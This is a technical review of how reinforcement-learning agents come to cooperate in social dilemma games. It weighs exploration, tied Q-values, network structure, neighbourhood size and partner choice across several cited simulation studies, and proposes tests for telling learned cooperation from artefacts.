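An agent has learned to cooperate if its Q-table gives cooperation the higher value because cooperating has earned it more. But a population can also cooperate in a fifth or a third of rounds because agents are repeating random first moves, exploring, or choosing between tied values. The cooperation level can be the same in all these cases, so we cannot tell from it which view is right. On the first view, partial cooperation should disappear as the agents' estimates improve, while on the fourth, it may be a stable strategy that the agents have not finished learning.

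### Static agents on a diluted lattice

In the basic model of Mangold and colleagues, agents with self-regarding states stay in place on a 100 by 100 lattice with some empty cells. All four Q-values in each agent's table start at zero. The agents play the weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2), and each agent's payoffs are summed over all its neighbours.

On each turn, the program picks one agent at random. That agent chooses an action, collects its payoff and updates its Q-table, while its neighbours keep their last actions. A step is 10,000 turns and a run is 20,000 steps, so on a full lattice each agent acts about 20,000 times. The learning rate is 0.75, the discount factor 0.8 and the exploration rate 0.02. The researchers averaged cooperation over the last tenth of each run, and over ten runs.

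Cooperation was lowest on the full lattice and rose steadily with the share of empty cells. When 90% of the cells were empty, it depended only weakly on T. It did not fall to zero at any density as T rose, although cooperators quickly die out under similar conditions when agents copy their neighbours by fixed rules.

Isolation explains much of the cooperation on sparse lattices. With 90% of the cells empty, an agent has no neighbours with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Its Q-values stay at zero, so it chooses at random and cooperates half the time. These agents alone would bring the cooperation level to about 0.33. With half the cells empty, only 0.5⁴ of the agents, or about 6%, are isolated, and they add about 0.03. On a full lattice no agent is isolated, so isolation can't explain the cooperation there.

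### The tie among defectors

Mangold and colleagues suggest that agents learn that nobody receives any reward if everyone defects, so the population settles into a mixture of cooperation and defection. This is partly right, because an agent's value for defection falls when its neighbours stop cooperating. But its table holds values only for its own actions, so it has no entry for what would happen if everyone changed, and an agent that starts cooperating among defectors still earns nothing.

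A simpler explanation is that in the weak dilemma, an agent whose neighbours all defect earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no incentive to defect.

Suppose an agent whose neighbours all defect has just defected too, and its values for that state are 5 for defection and 1 for cooperation. Each time it defects, the update rule multiplies the value of defection by 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. After ten turns the value is about 0.98, so the agent switches to cooperation, which has earned it nothing recently either. The value of cooperation then also falls towards zero, but never below it, so neither action can gain a lasting lead while the neighbours keep defecting.

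The agent's cooperation also encourages its neighbours to defect, because a neighbour that defects on its next turn earns T, which raises its value for defection. That value falls again once the agent stops cooperating, and the neighbour may then try cooperating itself. Cooperation can therefore keep reappearing without ever becoming the better choice. This would also explain why a higher T doesn't eliminate cooperation, since T has no effect on an agent surrounded by defectors.

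Lowering S from 0 to −0.1 would help separate the two explanations. Universal defection would still earn nothing, so if agents cooperate because they have learned this, cooperation should persist. But an agent that cooperated with four defectors would lose 0.4, so cooperating would no longer tie with defecting. If cooperation then fell to about 1%, the level that exploration alone produces at ε = 0.02, the tie would be the better explanation.

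The tie can't explain all partial cooperation on lattices. In the models of Ku and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, cooperating with a defector yields a payoff 0.1 lower than defecting does, yet agents cooperated in roughly 29% of rounds.

### Cooperation that fades and cooperation that comes in bursts

*Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies similar learners without a network, with each of 10,000 agents playing all the others. As in Mangold and colleagues' model, agents observe their own last action, start with tables of zeros and update one at a time, with an exploration rate of 0.02.

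Their prisoner's dilemma has no tie between cooperating and defecting against a defector. In one run the payoffs were R = 6, T = 7.5, P = 2 and S = 1.5, so cooperating against a defector earned 0.5 less. The learning rate and discount factor were both 0.9. Cooperation fell without oscillating and settled at ε/2, or 1%, the level exploration alone produces.

Here too, every agent earned less under mutual defection, 2 instead of 6, but the agents did not keep cooperating to avoid it. This favours the tie as the explanation for Mangold and colleagues' result. However, the comparison is imperfect because agents that play everyone have no local neighbourhood in which cooperation could affect what they earn later.

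All the agents eventually had the same Q-table. With these payoffs, in both rows, defecting is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and cooperating is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5. The value of cooperating after cooperation was the last of the four to settle.

An agent can cooperate for a long time before its table reaches these values. Suppose half of the others cooperate throughout, so cooperating earns 3.75 per turn and defecting earns 4.75. An agent whose first random choice was to cooperate gets a positive value for cooperation, while its value for defection is still zero. It therefore goes on cooperating, and this value approaches 37.5. The other three entries remain at zero until it explores. If it returns to cooperation after each random defection, its value for defecting after cooperation changes as follows:

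| Random defections so far | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 37.6 | 37.5 |

The agent prefers to defect after its third random defection, which takes about 300 turns because it defects at random once every 100 turns on average. Until then, cooperation has a much higher value in its Q-table than defection, but only because the agent happened to cooperate first.

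Zhang and colleagues also analysed an agent whose two actions have fixed payoffs, with defection paying more. Without exploration, the agent can settle into constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation between the two. Rare exploration moves it from constant cooperation to alternation and then to constant defection, where it stays. A larger payoff difference or more exploration speeds this up. Some partial cooperation may therefore come from agents that are partway through learning to defect.

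The oscillations in the paper's title occurred in the snowdrift game, not the prisoner's dilemma. In a snowdrift game, the best response to a defector is to cooperate, and the best response to a cooperator is to defect. With R = 6, T = 10, P = 2 and S = 4, for example, both actions earn the same when a third of the population cooperates. Zhang and colleagues found that cooperation stayed close to this kind of balance for a while, rose sharply and then fell back. They explain the cycle in these steps:

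1. While cooperation is near the balance point, both actions earn about the same. The two values in each row move closer together, so a small change in payoffs can make an agent switch.
2. By chance, a few more agents cooperate, which raises the payoffs of both actions. An agent that explores now records a higher payoff for the action it had not been using, and may switch to it.
3. Defectors outnumber cooperators, so more agents switch to cooperation than away from it. This raises payoffs again, and cooperation climbs quickly.
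4. Above the balance point, defecting earns more than cooperating. As agents discover this, cooperation falls back.

A higher discount factor made the bursts larger and less frequent, and a higher learning rate made them smaller and more frequent. More exploration made them larger and more frequent. When the discount factor was zero, random variation hid any oscillation.

The bursts raised average cooperation above the balance point. The donation game has no such point, so this cycle cannot explain the partial cooperation on Ku and colleagues' lattice. It does show that cooperation can rise and fall sharply even when its average looks steady.

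### Exploration with a shared neural network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) measured how exploration during training affects later cooperation. Their 900 agents play a donation game with b = 1 + c on a 30 by 30 lattice, and each observes its own last action and those of its four neighbours. One neural network learns from all the agents' experience and estimates Q-values for all of them, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that each learn a separate table.

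The agents use Boltzmann exploration. If the value of cooperation is 0.1 higher than that of defection, an agent cooperates about 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 52% at a temperature of 1. The temperature falls steadily over 95,000 rounds of training. Learning then stops, and the researchers measure cooperation over 5,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.1. They summarise exploration by the mean temperature in the first half of training, and average each result over 30 runs.

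At c = 0.25, cooperation was fairly high when the mean temperature was at or below about 0.2, and fell steadily at higher temperatures, where agents explore more. Weng and Lee also looked for the highest cost between 0.10 and 0.40 at which the cooperation level stayed above 0.55. This cost fell steadily as the mean temperature rose.

Weng and Lee attribute the decline to one network receiving conflicting experience from many agents. To test this, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The highest cost that cooperation could withstand again fell at first, but partly recovered at high temperatures. Separate networks may therefore have made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the groups cooperated so much less overall that the criterion had to be lowered from 0.55 to 0.15.

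When agents share a network, their preferences all change together, much as they do when agents share a table in self-play. The high cooperation at low temperatures may therefore not carry over to agents with separate tables.

Giving the network more information also helped. When the state included both the current temperature and the stage of training, cooperation no longer declined with exploration and even rose slightly. Adding only one of them gave less reliable results. This partly fits the second view, although the missing information was about the learning process, not about whether neighbours repay cooperation.

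Weng and Lee also found that the average absolute difference between the two actions' Q-values shrank towards zero as exploration increased. They interpret this as growing indifference, but indifferent agents would cooperate half the time. For cooperation to be as low as 20% at a temperature of 0.1, defection's Q-value must be about 0.14 higher than cooperation's. The absolute difference does not show which action had the higher value.

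The paper also reports a check in which agents always choose the action with the higher value, and cooperation still declined as exploration increased. But it describes setting the temperature to 1 for this check, which under its formula makes choices more random than a temperature of 0.1 would. The main results are therefore better evidence than this check that exploration changed what the network learned.

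Finally, Weng and Lee compared four networks with an average of four neighbours per agent, again at c = 0.25:

| Network | Cooperation as exploration increased |
|---|---|
| Square lattice | Fairly high, then falling |
| Modular, four neighbours each | Almost the same as the lattice |
| Random, four neighbours each | Almost the same as the lattice |
| Small-world | Low throughout |

The paper suggests that long-range links in the small-world network disrupted local coordination. But a random network also has many long-range links, and cooperation there matched cooperation on the lattice. The small-world network may have differed because its agents had unequal numbers of neighbours, which is common in such networks. The result therefore doesn't show that a lattice's local structure protects cooperation, although the paper's summary suggests that it does.

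### Four tests for learned cooperation

Four tests can help show where partial cooperation comes from. The table gives each view's predictions for a donation game in which agents keep exploring at a low, fixed rate. The second view's predictions assume that the agents' state hides any repayment, and the fourth view's assume that a stable cooperative strategy exists.

| Test | First view: payoffs reward defection | Second view: repayment is hidden | Third view: learning errors | Fourth view: own payoffs are enough |
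|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from defection | Cooperation stays near ε/2 | Stays near ε/2 until the state includes the missing information | Returns only by chance or through optimistic starting values | Returns, perhaps slowly, and lasts |
| Change ε | Level follows ε/2 | Level follows ε/2 | Less exploration prolongs mistaken cooperation | Survives across a range of rates; more early exploration may help it start |
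| Freeze learning and stop exploring | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Some remains, but cooperators would earn more by defecting | Remains, and no agent gains by defecting |
| Compare the two Q-values in each state | Defection ahead by about c | Defection ahead by about c | Differences are unstable or do not match actual returns | Cooperation ahead wherever the strategy prescribes it |

The first and second views make the same predictions unless the experiment changes what agents observe. If cooperation appears when the state also records the agent's own action and its neighbours' responses, that supports the second view. If cooperation still doesn't appear, the neighbours may not be repaying it.

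Starting the agents from defection removes the cooperation that comes from random first moves. Their starting Q-values matter too, because a high value for cooperation would soon bring it back even if every agent defected in the first round. With Ku and colleagues' payoffs and settings, starting every row of the Q-table at the values for permanent mutual defection (0.055 for defecting and −0.045 for cooperating) removes this optimistic bias.

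Exploration should also stay at its usual rate. Geng and colleagues started some runs from defection, but those runs began with fully random actions, so they do not show that a population exploring at 1% would escape defection.

In one set of two-player experiments, Zheng, Ding and colleagues had both agents observe the last action of the same player and tried all 16 combinations of starting preferences. Mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome at c = 0.1, and mutual defection was the only one at c = 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3, the outcome depended on the starting preferences, so a single run could have been misleading.

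Zheng, Ding and colleagues found that when each agent observed only its partner's last action, cooperation collapsed even if both agents initially preferred it in every state. Random defections gradually made defection look better, one agent began exploiting the other, and eventually both defected. Even a high level of early cooperation in such a pair is therefore temporary.

**Changing the exploration rate** can help test whether cooperation is learned. If exploration alone causes cooperation, doubling ε should double the cooperation level, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. If cooperation is well above ε/2 and falls when ε rises, agents may have been cooperating because they rarely tried defection. For example, the tie that keeps pairs cooperating in Geng and colleagues' one-shot game disappears once exploration is high enough.

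But exploration can also disrupt a stable strategy, so a fall in cooperation does not prove error. More exploration can even increase cooperation. In the changing environment studied in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation when exploration was weak. At an intermediate level of exploration, all of them did except those that made an action certain from the start.

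Cooperation also depends on which agents explore. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), cooperation increases when agents with a poor reputation explore more than those with a good one. Two populations with the same average exploration rate may therefore behave differently.

Experimenters should vary the exploration rate during training but measure every result at the same rate, as Weng and Lee did. Otherwise, a change in cooperation may come from random actions rather than from what the agents learned.

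Measuring cooperation again with both updates and exploration turned off shows which actions the Q-tables favor at that moment. Any cooperation that disappears came from exploration. The cooperation that remains may still be a mistake, as with the agent above that would prefer cooperation until its third random defection. Tied values also remain when learning stops, so Mangold and colleagues' isolated agents, for example, would continue to choose at random.

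To test whether the remaining cooperation benefits agents more than defection would, an experimenter could let one agent keep learning, with plenty of exploration, while all the others keep their frozen tables. Its neighbours would follow fixed rules, so its estimates would no longer lag behind changes in their behaviour. If it switches to defection, its earlier cooperation was probably an error, but if it keeps cooperating, its neighbours reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Repeating this for many agents would show how much of the population's cooperation is worthwhile for the cooperators.

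Experimenters should compare the Q-values of cooperation and defection in each state and record which is higher, both for individual agents and on average, since the two results can differ, as they did on Ku and colleagues' lattice. They should also repeat the comparison over time and count how often each agent has tried each action, because a large lead for cooperation means little if the agent has defected only twice.

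Sheng and colleagues compared the values in their mixed population of learners and copiers. Learners with no neighbouring copiers preferred defection, on average, in all ten states. With one neighbouring copier, learners began to choose cooperation, and with two or more they preferred it in every state. The learners' preferences therefore varied with how reliably their neighbours responded.

This makes the 29% cooperation among learners alone look more like a result of errors, since learners without a copier beside them generally valued defection more. Starting that population from defection, at its usual exploration rate, would show whether it can reach 29% again without random starting values.

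## Do larger neighbourhoods or different networks help?

A network determines which agents play each other, so its shape might raise cooperation without changing the agents' rewards. It does so in many models where agents copy successful neighbours. Agents that learn only from their own payoffs mostly don't get this benefit, and they usually cooperate less as their neighbourhoods grow.

### How copying protects cooperation

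Network reciprocity is cooperation that survives because cooperators cluster and mostly meet one another. Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated it in 1992 with agents playing the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. Each agent copied the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff was higher than its own (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*). Clusters of cooperators survived because the agents inside them earned more than the defectors at their edges.

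Suppose that cooperators fill one half of a large lattice and defectors fill the other, with a straight border between them. With the running example's payoffs (b = 1.1, c = 0.1, averaged over four neighbours), the agents earn the following:

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff now | Payoff if it alone switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the border | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Cooperator at the border | 3 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
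| Defector at the border | 1 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Defector away from the border | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Under Nowak and May's rule, a defector at the border copies the cooperator beside it, which earns 0.725. A cooperator at the border keeps cooperating, because its highest-earning neighbour is the cooperator behind it, which earns 1.0. The cooperating half therefore advances by one row each round.

A Q-learner has no information about its neighbours' payoffs, so it can compare only what its own two actions have earned. The last column shows that every agent earns 0.1 more by defecting. The same position on the border therefore leads a copying agent to cooperate and a learning agent to defect.

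Copying can also limit how far defection spreads from a single agent. If one agent defects among cooperators, it earns 1.1 and its four neighbours copy it. Each of these four then earns only 0.825, so the cooperators beside them copy a cooperating neighbour that earns 1.0, and defection stops spreading at five agents.

The effect depends on how agents copy. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Roca and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increased significantly only under Nowak and May's rule. The gain was small when agents copied a random neighbour with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) reports better results for such rules, with cooperation on every kind of static network, at levels that vary with the network and the payoffs.

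Roca and colleagues also studied agents that, instead of copying their neighbours, choose the action that would have earned them the most against their neighbours' last actions. They placed these agents on lattices and on random, small-world and scale-free networks. When cooperators and defectors started in equal numbers, the outcome was practically the same on every network, and in the prisoner's dilemma it was defection. A Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards and estimated its payoffs accurately would behave the same way.

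### Hubs that neighbours copy

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that scale-free networks strongly favour cooperation among copying agents. The hubs, the few agents with very many links, usually cooperate and hold the cooperating population together.

The usual explanation is that a hub earns more than its neighbours when agents add up their payoffs. Take a hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. It earns 22.5 by cooperating or 27.5 by defecting, while an agent with four neighbours can earn at most 4.4, so the neighbours copy the hub. When the hub cooperates, its payoff rises towards 50 as cooperation spreads among them. Defection spreads in the same way, but it lowers the hub's payoff towards zero until the hub copies a more successful cooperator.

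A learning hub also earns 5 more by defecting, but its neighbours follow their own Q-tables instead of copying it, so the hub's defection does not necessarily lead to the same loss.

### A simpler learner that forms clusters

Agents can form cooperative clusters without copying if they use a different learning rule. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, studied the Bush–Mosteller model. Each agent in this model has a probability of cooperating, rather than Q-values, and an aspiration level, which is the payoff it regards as good enough. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above this level, and less likely if it was below.

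The researchers placed 100 of these agents on a ring, had them play a donation game, and either kept them in place or shuffled them all after each round. Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation only when b/c was large and agents had few neighbours. With two neighbours, it helped at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2.

The payoffs suggest why. With an aspiration level of 1, which the researchers used in their main example, an agent with two neighbours can earn the following:

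| Benefit and cost | Action | Both neighbours cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 6, c = 1 | Cooperate | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| b = 6, c = 1 | Defect | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| b = 2, c = 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b = 2, c = 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At b = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to lift a cooperator's payoff above its aspiration level. A payoff of 2, for example, raises its probability of cooperating from 0.8 to about 0.84. Two cooperators therefore reinforce each other's cooperation as long as they remain neighbours. At b = 2, cooperation never earns more than the aspiration level, so no payoff can strengthen it.

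The defector's payoff is still higher by c in every column. A Bush–Mosteller agent does not learn this, because it compares each payoff with a fixed standard and never with the payoff of the other action. A Q-learner does compare the two actions' payoffs, so it is more prone to defect.

These results describe early cooperation. Ezaki and Masuda started every agent with an 80% chance of cooperating, to match experiments with people, and averaged cooperation over the first 25 rounds. They also mention earlier simulations by Giulio Cimini and Angel Sánchez in which this kind of learning produced no network reciprocity.

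Their purpose was to explain human behaviour. In most laboratory experiments, the network's shape did not affect how much people cooperated. One later experiment found that fixed neighbours helped when b/c was larger than the number of neighbours. Evolutionary theory predicts the same condition for some copying rules. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may disagree with experiments partly because the models assume that people copy successful neighbours by fixed rules.

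Ku and colleagues used a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 11 on a lattice, so the evolutionary condition would favour cooperation among agents with up to ten neighbours, but their Q-learners did best with far fewer.

### From one neighbour to twelve

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 12 among 2,500 agents on a lattice. They measured cooperation at the end of each of 50 runs of 2 million rounds. Agents drew their neighbours at random from the nearest cells first. The first four came from the cells above, below, left and right, the next four from the diagonals, and the last four from slightly further away.

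Cooperation was lowest with one neighbour, peaked at about three, and then declined. The agents' behaviour also changed:

- **One neighbour:** Agents defected persistently and changed action in about 2% of rounds. The researchers attribute this to exploration, although exploration alone would account for only about 1%.
- **Two neighbours:** Spells of cooperation lasted about 8 rounds and spells of defection about 20.
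- **Three neighbours:** The spells shortened to about 6 and 15 rounds.
- **Twelve neighbours:** Agents cooperated for about one round at a time but changed action in 14% of rounds. This implies a cooperation level of roughly 7%.

Even near the peak, the average agent preferred defection in every state. Cooperation came from a minority of agents whose Q-tables favoured it. In almost every state, this minority was largest when agents had three neighbours.

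Ku and colleagues treat the number of neighbours as a measure of how much information an agent has. In their view, an agent with one neighbour observes too little to find opportunities for reciprocity, while an agent with twelve has more states than it can learn about. But adding neighbours in the experiment also changes how many games an agent plays, how much each neighbour contributes to its payoff, and how many others its action affects.

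The links may also be one-way. Each agent draws its own neighbours, and Ku and colleagues do not mention making the choice mutual. If it is not, a neighbour that has not drawn the agent in return does not observe it and cannot respond to it. The chance that a neighbour has drawn the agent in return is one in four when each agent has one neighbour, three in four with three neighbours, and certain with four. Some of the rise between one and four neighbours could therefore come from more agents being able to respond to each other.

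This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation followed a similar pattern on scale-free networks, where links are mutual. It was higher among agents with four neighbours than among those with two, then fell among agents with more. Links on the lattice are also all mutual at four, eight and twelve neighbours, so the fall there doesn't depend on one-way links either.

### Why larger neighbourhoods cooperate less

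When agents copy one another, large neighbourhoods break up the compact clusters that protect cooperators. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious clusters among their Q-learners, so they attribute the decline in cooperation to incomplete learning, which they think leaves behaviour nearly random.

In support of this, raising the learning rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where agents have less experience of each state and may benefit from learning faster. But agents acting at random would cooperate in half of all rounds, not 7%. And because a table that counts neighbours cannot credit cooperation with later replies, agents that finished learning should defect more.

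Larger neighbourhoods also weaken reciprocity. Neighbours' replies cover the cost of cooperating when γpb is greater than c, where p is how much one more cooperator raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating. If that probability rises by m in total as the share of cooperating neighbours goes from none to all, then p is m/k, and the condition becomes

γmb/k > c, or k < γmb/c

With the running example's payoffs and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9.9m neighbours. If m is 0.5, agents recover the cost with up to four neighbours but not five. They would still need a table that could record the connection.

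A third possibility is that more neighbours make the cost of cooperation easier to detect. When an agent has few neighbours, its average payoff varies widely because each neighbour's choice changes it a lot. If each neighbour cooperates independently 29% of the time, the standard deviation of the average payoff is about 0.25 with four neighbours, 0.14 with twelve and 0.05 with a hundred. The cost is always 0.1, which is less than half the standard deviation for an agent with four neighbours but twice the standard deviation for a hub with a hundred.

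Consistent with this, agents with twelve neighbours often try cooperation but give it up after about one round. The explanation doesn't cover agents with one neighbour, whose payoffs would vary most if that neighbour sometimes cooperated. But once two agents have both settled into defection, their payoffs hardly vary and they have little reason to try anything else.

Ku and colleagues also built a simplified model of the lattice that leaves out which agents are next to each other. It takes the share of agents that prefer cooperation in each state from the simulations. If s of an agent's neighbours cooperated in the last round, the model assumes that all its neighbours are in state s too, and draws their next actions independently. This reproduces the rise and fall in cooperation, so the overall pattern doesn't require clusters. But because the model takes the agents' preferences from the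 simulations, it cannot explain them. It is also least accurate with two to four neighbours, where the researchers found correlations between neighbours' actions. Local structure may therefore matter somewhat where cooperation is highest.

### More neighbours can help when cooperation pays

Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, found that neighbourhood size had the opposite effect. Their 100 agents had between 2 and 40 neighbours and played a mix of one-shot and repeated games. In a repeated game, cooperating meant playing Tit-for-Tat. Agents could give up some payoff to find out which kind of game they were in, or act without knowing.

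When repeated games were rare, agents that acted without knowing whether a game was repeated cooperated about 10% of the time, however many neighbours they had. As repeated games became more common, these agents switched to cooperation, and those with more neighbours switched at a lower share of repeated games. Agents with two neighbours switched only when more than half of the games were repeated.

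Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason to future research, but it may lie in their learning rule. An agent can choose differently against different neighbours. After each round, it compares the average payoffs of its two actions and makes the better one more likely. If it used only one action in that round, it has nothing to compare and learns nothing. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time and always acts without knowing the game uses both actions in 18% of rounds if it has two neighbours and in about 98% if it has forty.

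More neighbours therefore help these agents learn which action earns more reward. They learn to cooperate when repeated games are common, but would learn to defect in a donation game on a lattice.

### Learning hubs defect

On Ku and colleagues' scale-free networks, agents with few links cooperated fairly often, while hubs cooperated almost never. Copying agents show the reverse pattern. Hubs also defected for very long spells, unlike agents with twelve neighbours on the lattice, which switched frequently.

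Hubs should have the most to gain from reciprocity. A hub makes up a quarter of what an agent with four neighbours observes, so its cooperation could noticeably change that agent's behaviour. An agent linked mostly to hubs has far less influence over them. If neighbours' reciprocity determined who cooperated, hubs would cooperate more than the agents around them.

The hubs' defection suggests that reciprocity does not sustain cooperation in the rest of the network. It fits better with the idea that having many neighbours makes it easier for an agent to detect that cooperating lowers its own payoff, since hubs have the steadiest average payoffs. Incomplete learning may also contribute, because a hub with a hundred neighbours has 101 rows in its table. But it would mainly visit the rows close to its usual number of cooperating neighbours, and could learn their values well.

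Ku and colleagues averaged each agent's payoffs over its neighbours, so hubs did not earn the large totals that make them influential among agents that copy their neighbours. Averaging makes little difference for Q-learners. Summing the payoffs would multiply all of an agent's rewards by its number of neighbours, but the same action would still have the higher value once the effect of the starting values had faded.

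An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found similar cooperation on many networks. That finding does not contradict these results, because the study measured whole populations after only 5,000 rounds and its agents' exploration could account for much of their cooperation.

### Why the lattice needs so much patience

Cooperation was negligible at discount factors (γ) of 0.7 or lower for every number of neighbours that Ku and colleagues tested. With only two agents and the same payoffs, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Grim Trigger need a discount factor of only about 0.1 to be stable. Several differences between the two cases could explain the gap.

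The two-player thresholds apply to two strategies that require an agent to remember its own last action. The lattice agents cannot use these strategies because their neighbour-counting state does not record that action, so the threshold of 0.1 does not predict when they will cooperate.

Neighbours may also reply slowly. If they reply in the next round, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 only moderately reduces the limit on neighbourhood size, from 9.9m to 7.7m. But a typical spell of defection lasts about 15 rounds, and a reply that arrives after ten rounds keeps 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and less than 3% at γ = 0.7.

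Errors in the Q-values also shrink when γ is lower. Unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 but about 3.3 at γ = 0.7. The loss of 0.1 is therefore 1% of that value at γ = 0.9 and 3% at γ = 0.7, so a mistaken estimate of future rewards is less likely to outweigh it at γ = 0.7. Permanent mutual defection is worth about 0.02 at γ = 0.7, so nearly all starting values between 0 and 1 are still optimistic, and optimism doesn't explain the difference.

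If agents updated the values of both actions every round, as in Xu and Zhao's comparison, the difference between those values would settle at −0.1 in every row they kept visiting, whatever the discount factor γ, and only random cooperation would remain. A higher γ can therefore support cooperation on this lattice only because agents update one action at a time. The effect could come from outdated estimates, from habits that link an agent's action with its neighbours' later replies, or from both.

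### Density and distance in three kinds of network

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested 300 networks of 32 agents. The agents were deep Q-learners, which estimate Q-values with small neural networks instead of tables. Each agent met one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, so it could defect against that neighbour without harming the others in the same round. It observed only the last action of the neighbour it met.

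The payoffs amount to a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with 0.2 subtracted from each player's payoff. The discount factor was 0.99 and the exploration rate 0.05. After 100,000 rounds, the researchers measured how often both players defected. They compared this with the average path length, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

| Network | What the researchers varied | Mutual defection |
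|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance of a link between any two agents, from 10% to 100% | Complete in most runs above 20%; over 80% in all but one run with paths shorter than 2.5 |
| Small-world | Share of links moved to random places, with four neighbours per agent on average | Below 60% with paths longer than 3.5; above 90% in some runs with paths shorter than 3 |
| Scale-free | Links added with each new agent, from one to four | At most 60% with paths longer than 3; over 80% in many runs with paths shorter than 2.5 |

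Denser networks had more mutual defection. In the random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the chance of a link between any two agents was above 20% (about six neighbours per agent on average).

Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is more likely to meet a different strategy each time, so it has less chance to benefit from repeated games with partners that reciprocate. Against a partner that always plays Tit-for-Tat, constant cooperation is worth 20 at γ = 0.99 and constant defection about −19.5. Cooperation's advantage shrinks as γ falls and disappears at 0.2, which is c/b.

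This argument depends on neighbours having different strategies. If they all reciprocated in the same way, it would not matter which one the agent met next, because each could observe the agent's last action. The agents also have the same difficulty as agents with neighbour-counting tables, because their state omits their own last action.

The small-world networks all average four neighbours per agent, so density cannot explain the differences between them. A ring of 32 agents with no moved links has an average path length of about 4.4, and moving links creates shortcuts that reduce it. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads through the population faster when paths are short.

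But shortcuts should help cooperation spread too, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why defection spreads more easily. Moving links also gives agents unequal numbers of neighbours and makes an agent's neighbours less likely to be linked to each other. The experiment shows that rewiring reduces cooperation, but not that path length is the cause.

Mutual defection can be rare without mutual cooperation being common, because one player may be exploiting the other. The results for sparse networks therefore cannot show how close those agents came to full cooperation.

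### Choosing a partner and recognising it

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let each agent choose any other agent to play. Each agent used a separate neural network to learn whom to choose, and the reward was still only the agent's own payoff. The researchers varied how many of a partner's past actions agents observed (1, 5 or 10) and whether agents could also identify the partner. They ran each combination 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

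Letting agents choose their partners made mutual cooperation common when agents could not identify each other. With random partners, most runs on dense networks ended in complete mutual defection. Choice helps because agents with a record of cooperation attract more partners. A defector that chooses one of these agents may also face retaliation, because some of them cooperate only with cooperators.

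A longer history did not significantly change the final level of cooperation, but cooperation developed more slowly. It rose quickly within 50,000 rounds when agents observed one past action, and took until about 100,000 rounds to peak when they observed five or ten. Son and colleagues explain that one action does not show whether an agent always cooperates or would retaliate. A longer history reveals the difference because agents that retaliate have some defections in it. Defectors can use this information to find unconditional cooperators, and they exploit them until most have learned to retaliate.

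Knowing the partner's identity had a larger effect. When agents also observed one past action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games early on but ended below 30%. With five or ten past actions, it ended above 50%, which was not clearly different from the results without identity.

The researchers attribute the harm to cooperative agents having more to learn than defectors. A defector needs to learn only how to exploit the partner it has chosen, but a cooperative agent is chosen by many partners and has to learn separately how to respond to each one that defects. With a longer history, agents can rely more on a partner's behaviour than on its identity, and apply what they learn from one partner to another.

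These results complicate the second view, because agents may cooperate less with more information if it helps defectors choose victims or spreads the agents' experience over too many states.

### A limit on group size

Geng and colleagues derived a limit on the group size k, counting the agent itself, that can sustain full cooperation in their public goods game with a changing environment. The game multiplies contributions of 1 by r_A when the environment is rich and by a smaller factor, r_B, when it is poor.

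Suppose everyone contributes and the environment is rich. An agent that defects once keeps its contribution of 1 but loses its share of the return on that contribution, r_A/k. Its immediate gain is 1 − r_A/k.

The environment then becomes poor with probability 1/k. If it does, every agent earns r_A − r_B less in the next round, after which full cooperation restores the rich environment. The expected loss is γ(r_A − r_B)/k. Cooperation is the better choice when this loss exceeds the gain:

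γ(r_A − r_B)/k > 1 − r_A/k, or k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

The simulations use r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, so the limit on group size is 2.8 + 0.999 × 1.6, or about 4.4. Groups of up to four can therefore sustain full cooperation. In a group of four, an agent gains 0.30 by defecting but loses about 0.40 later.

Agents must also prefer to cooperate when the environment is poor. A single defection then always prevents recovery, so the later loss is γ(r_A − r_B), or about 1.6. This is more than the agent could save by not contributing, whatever the group size. Geng and colleagues state the limit for γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1, which guarantees this second condition.

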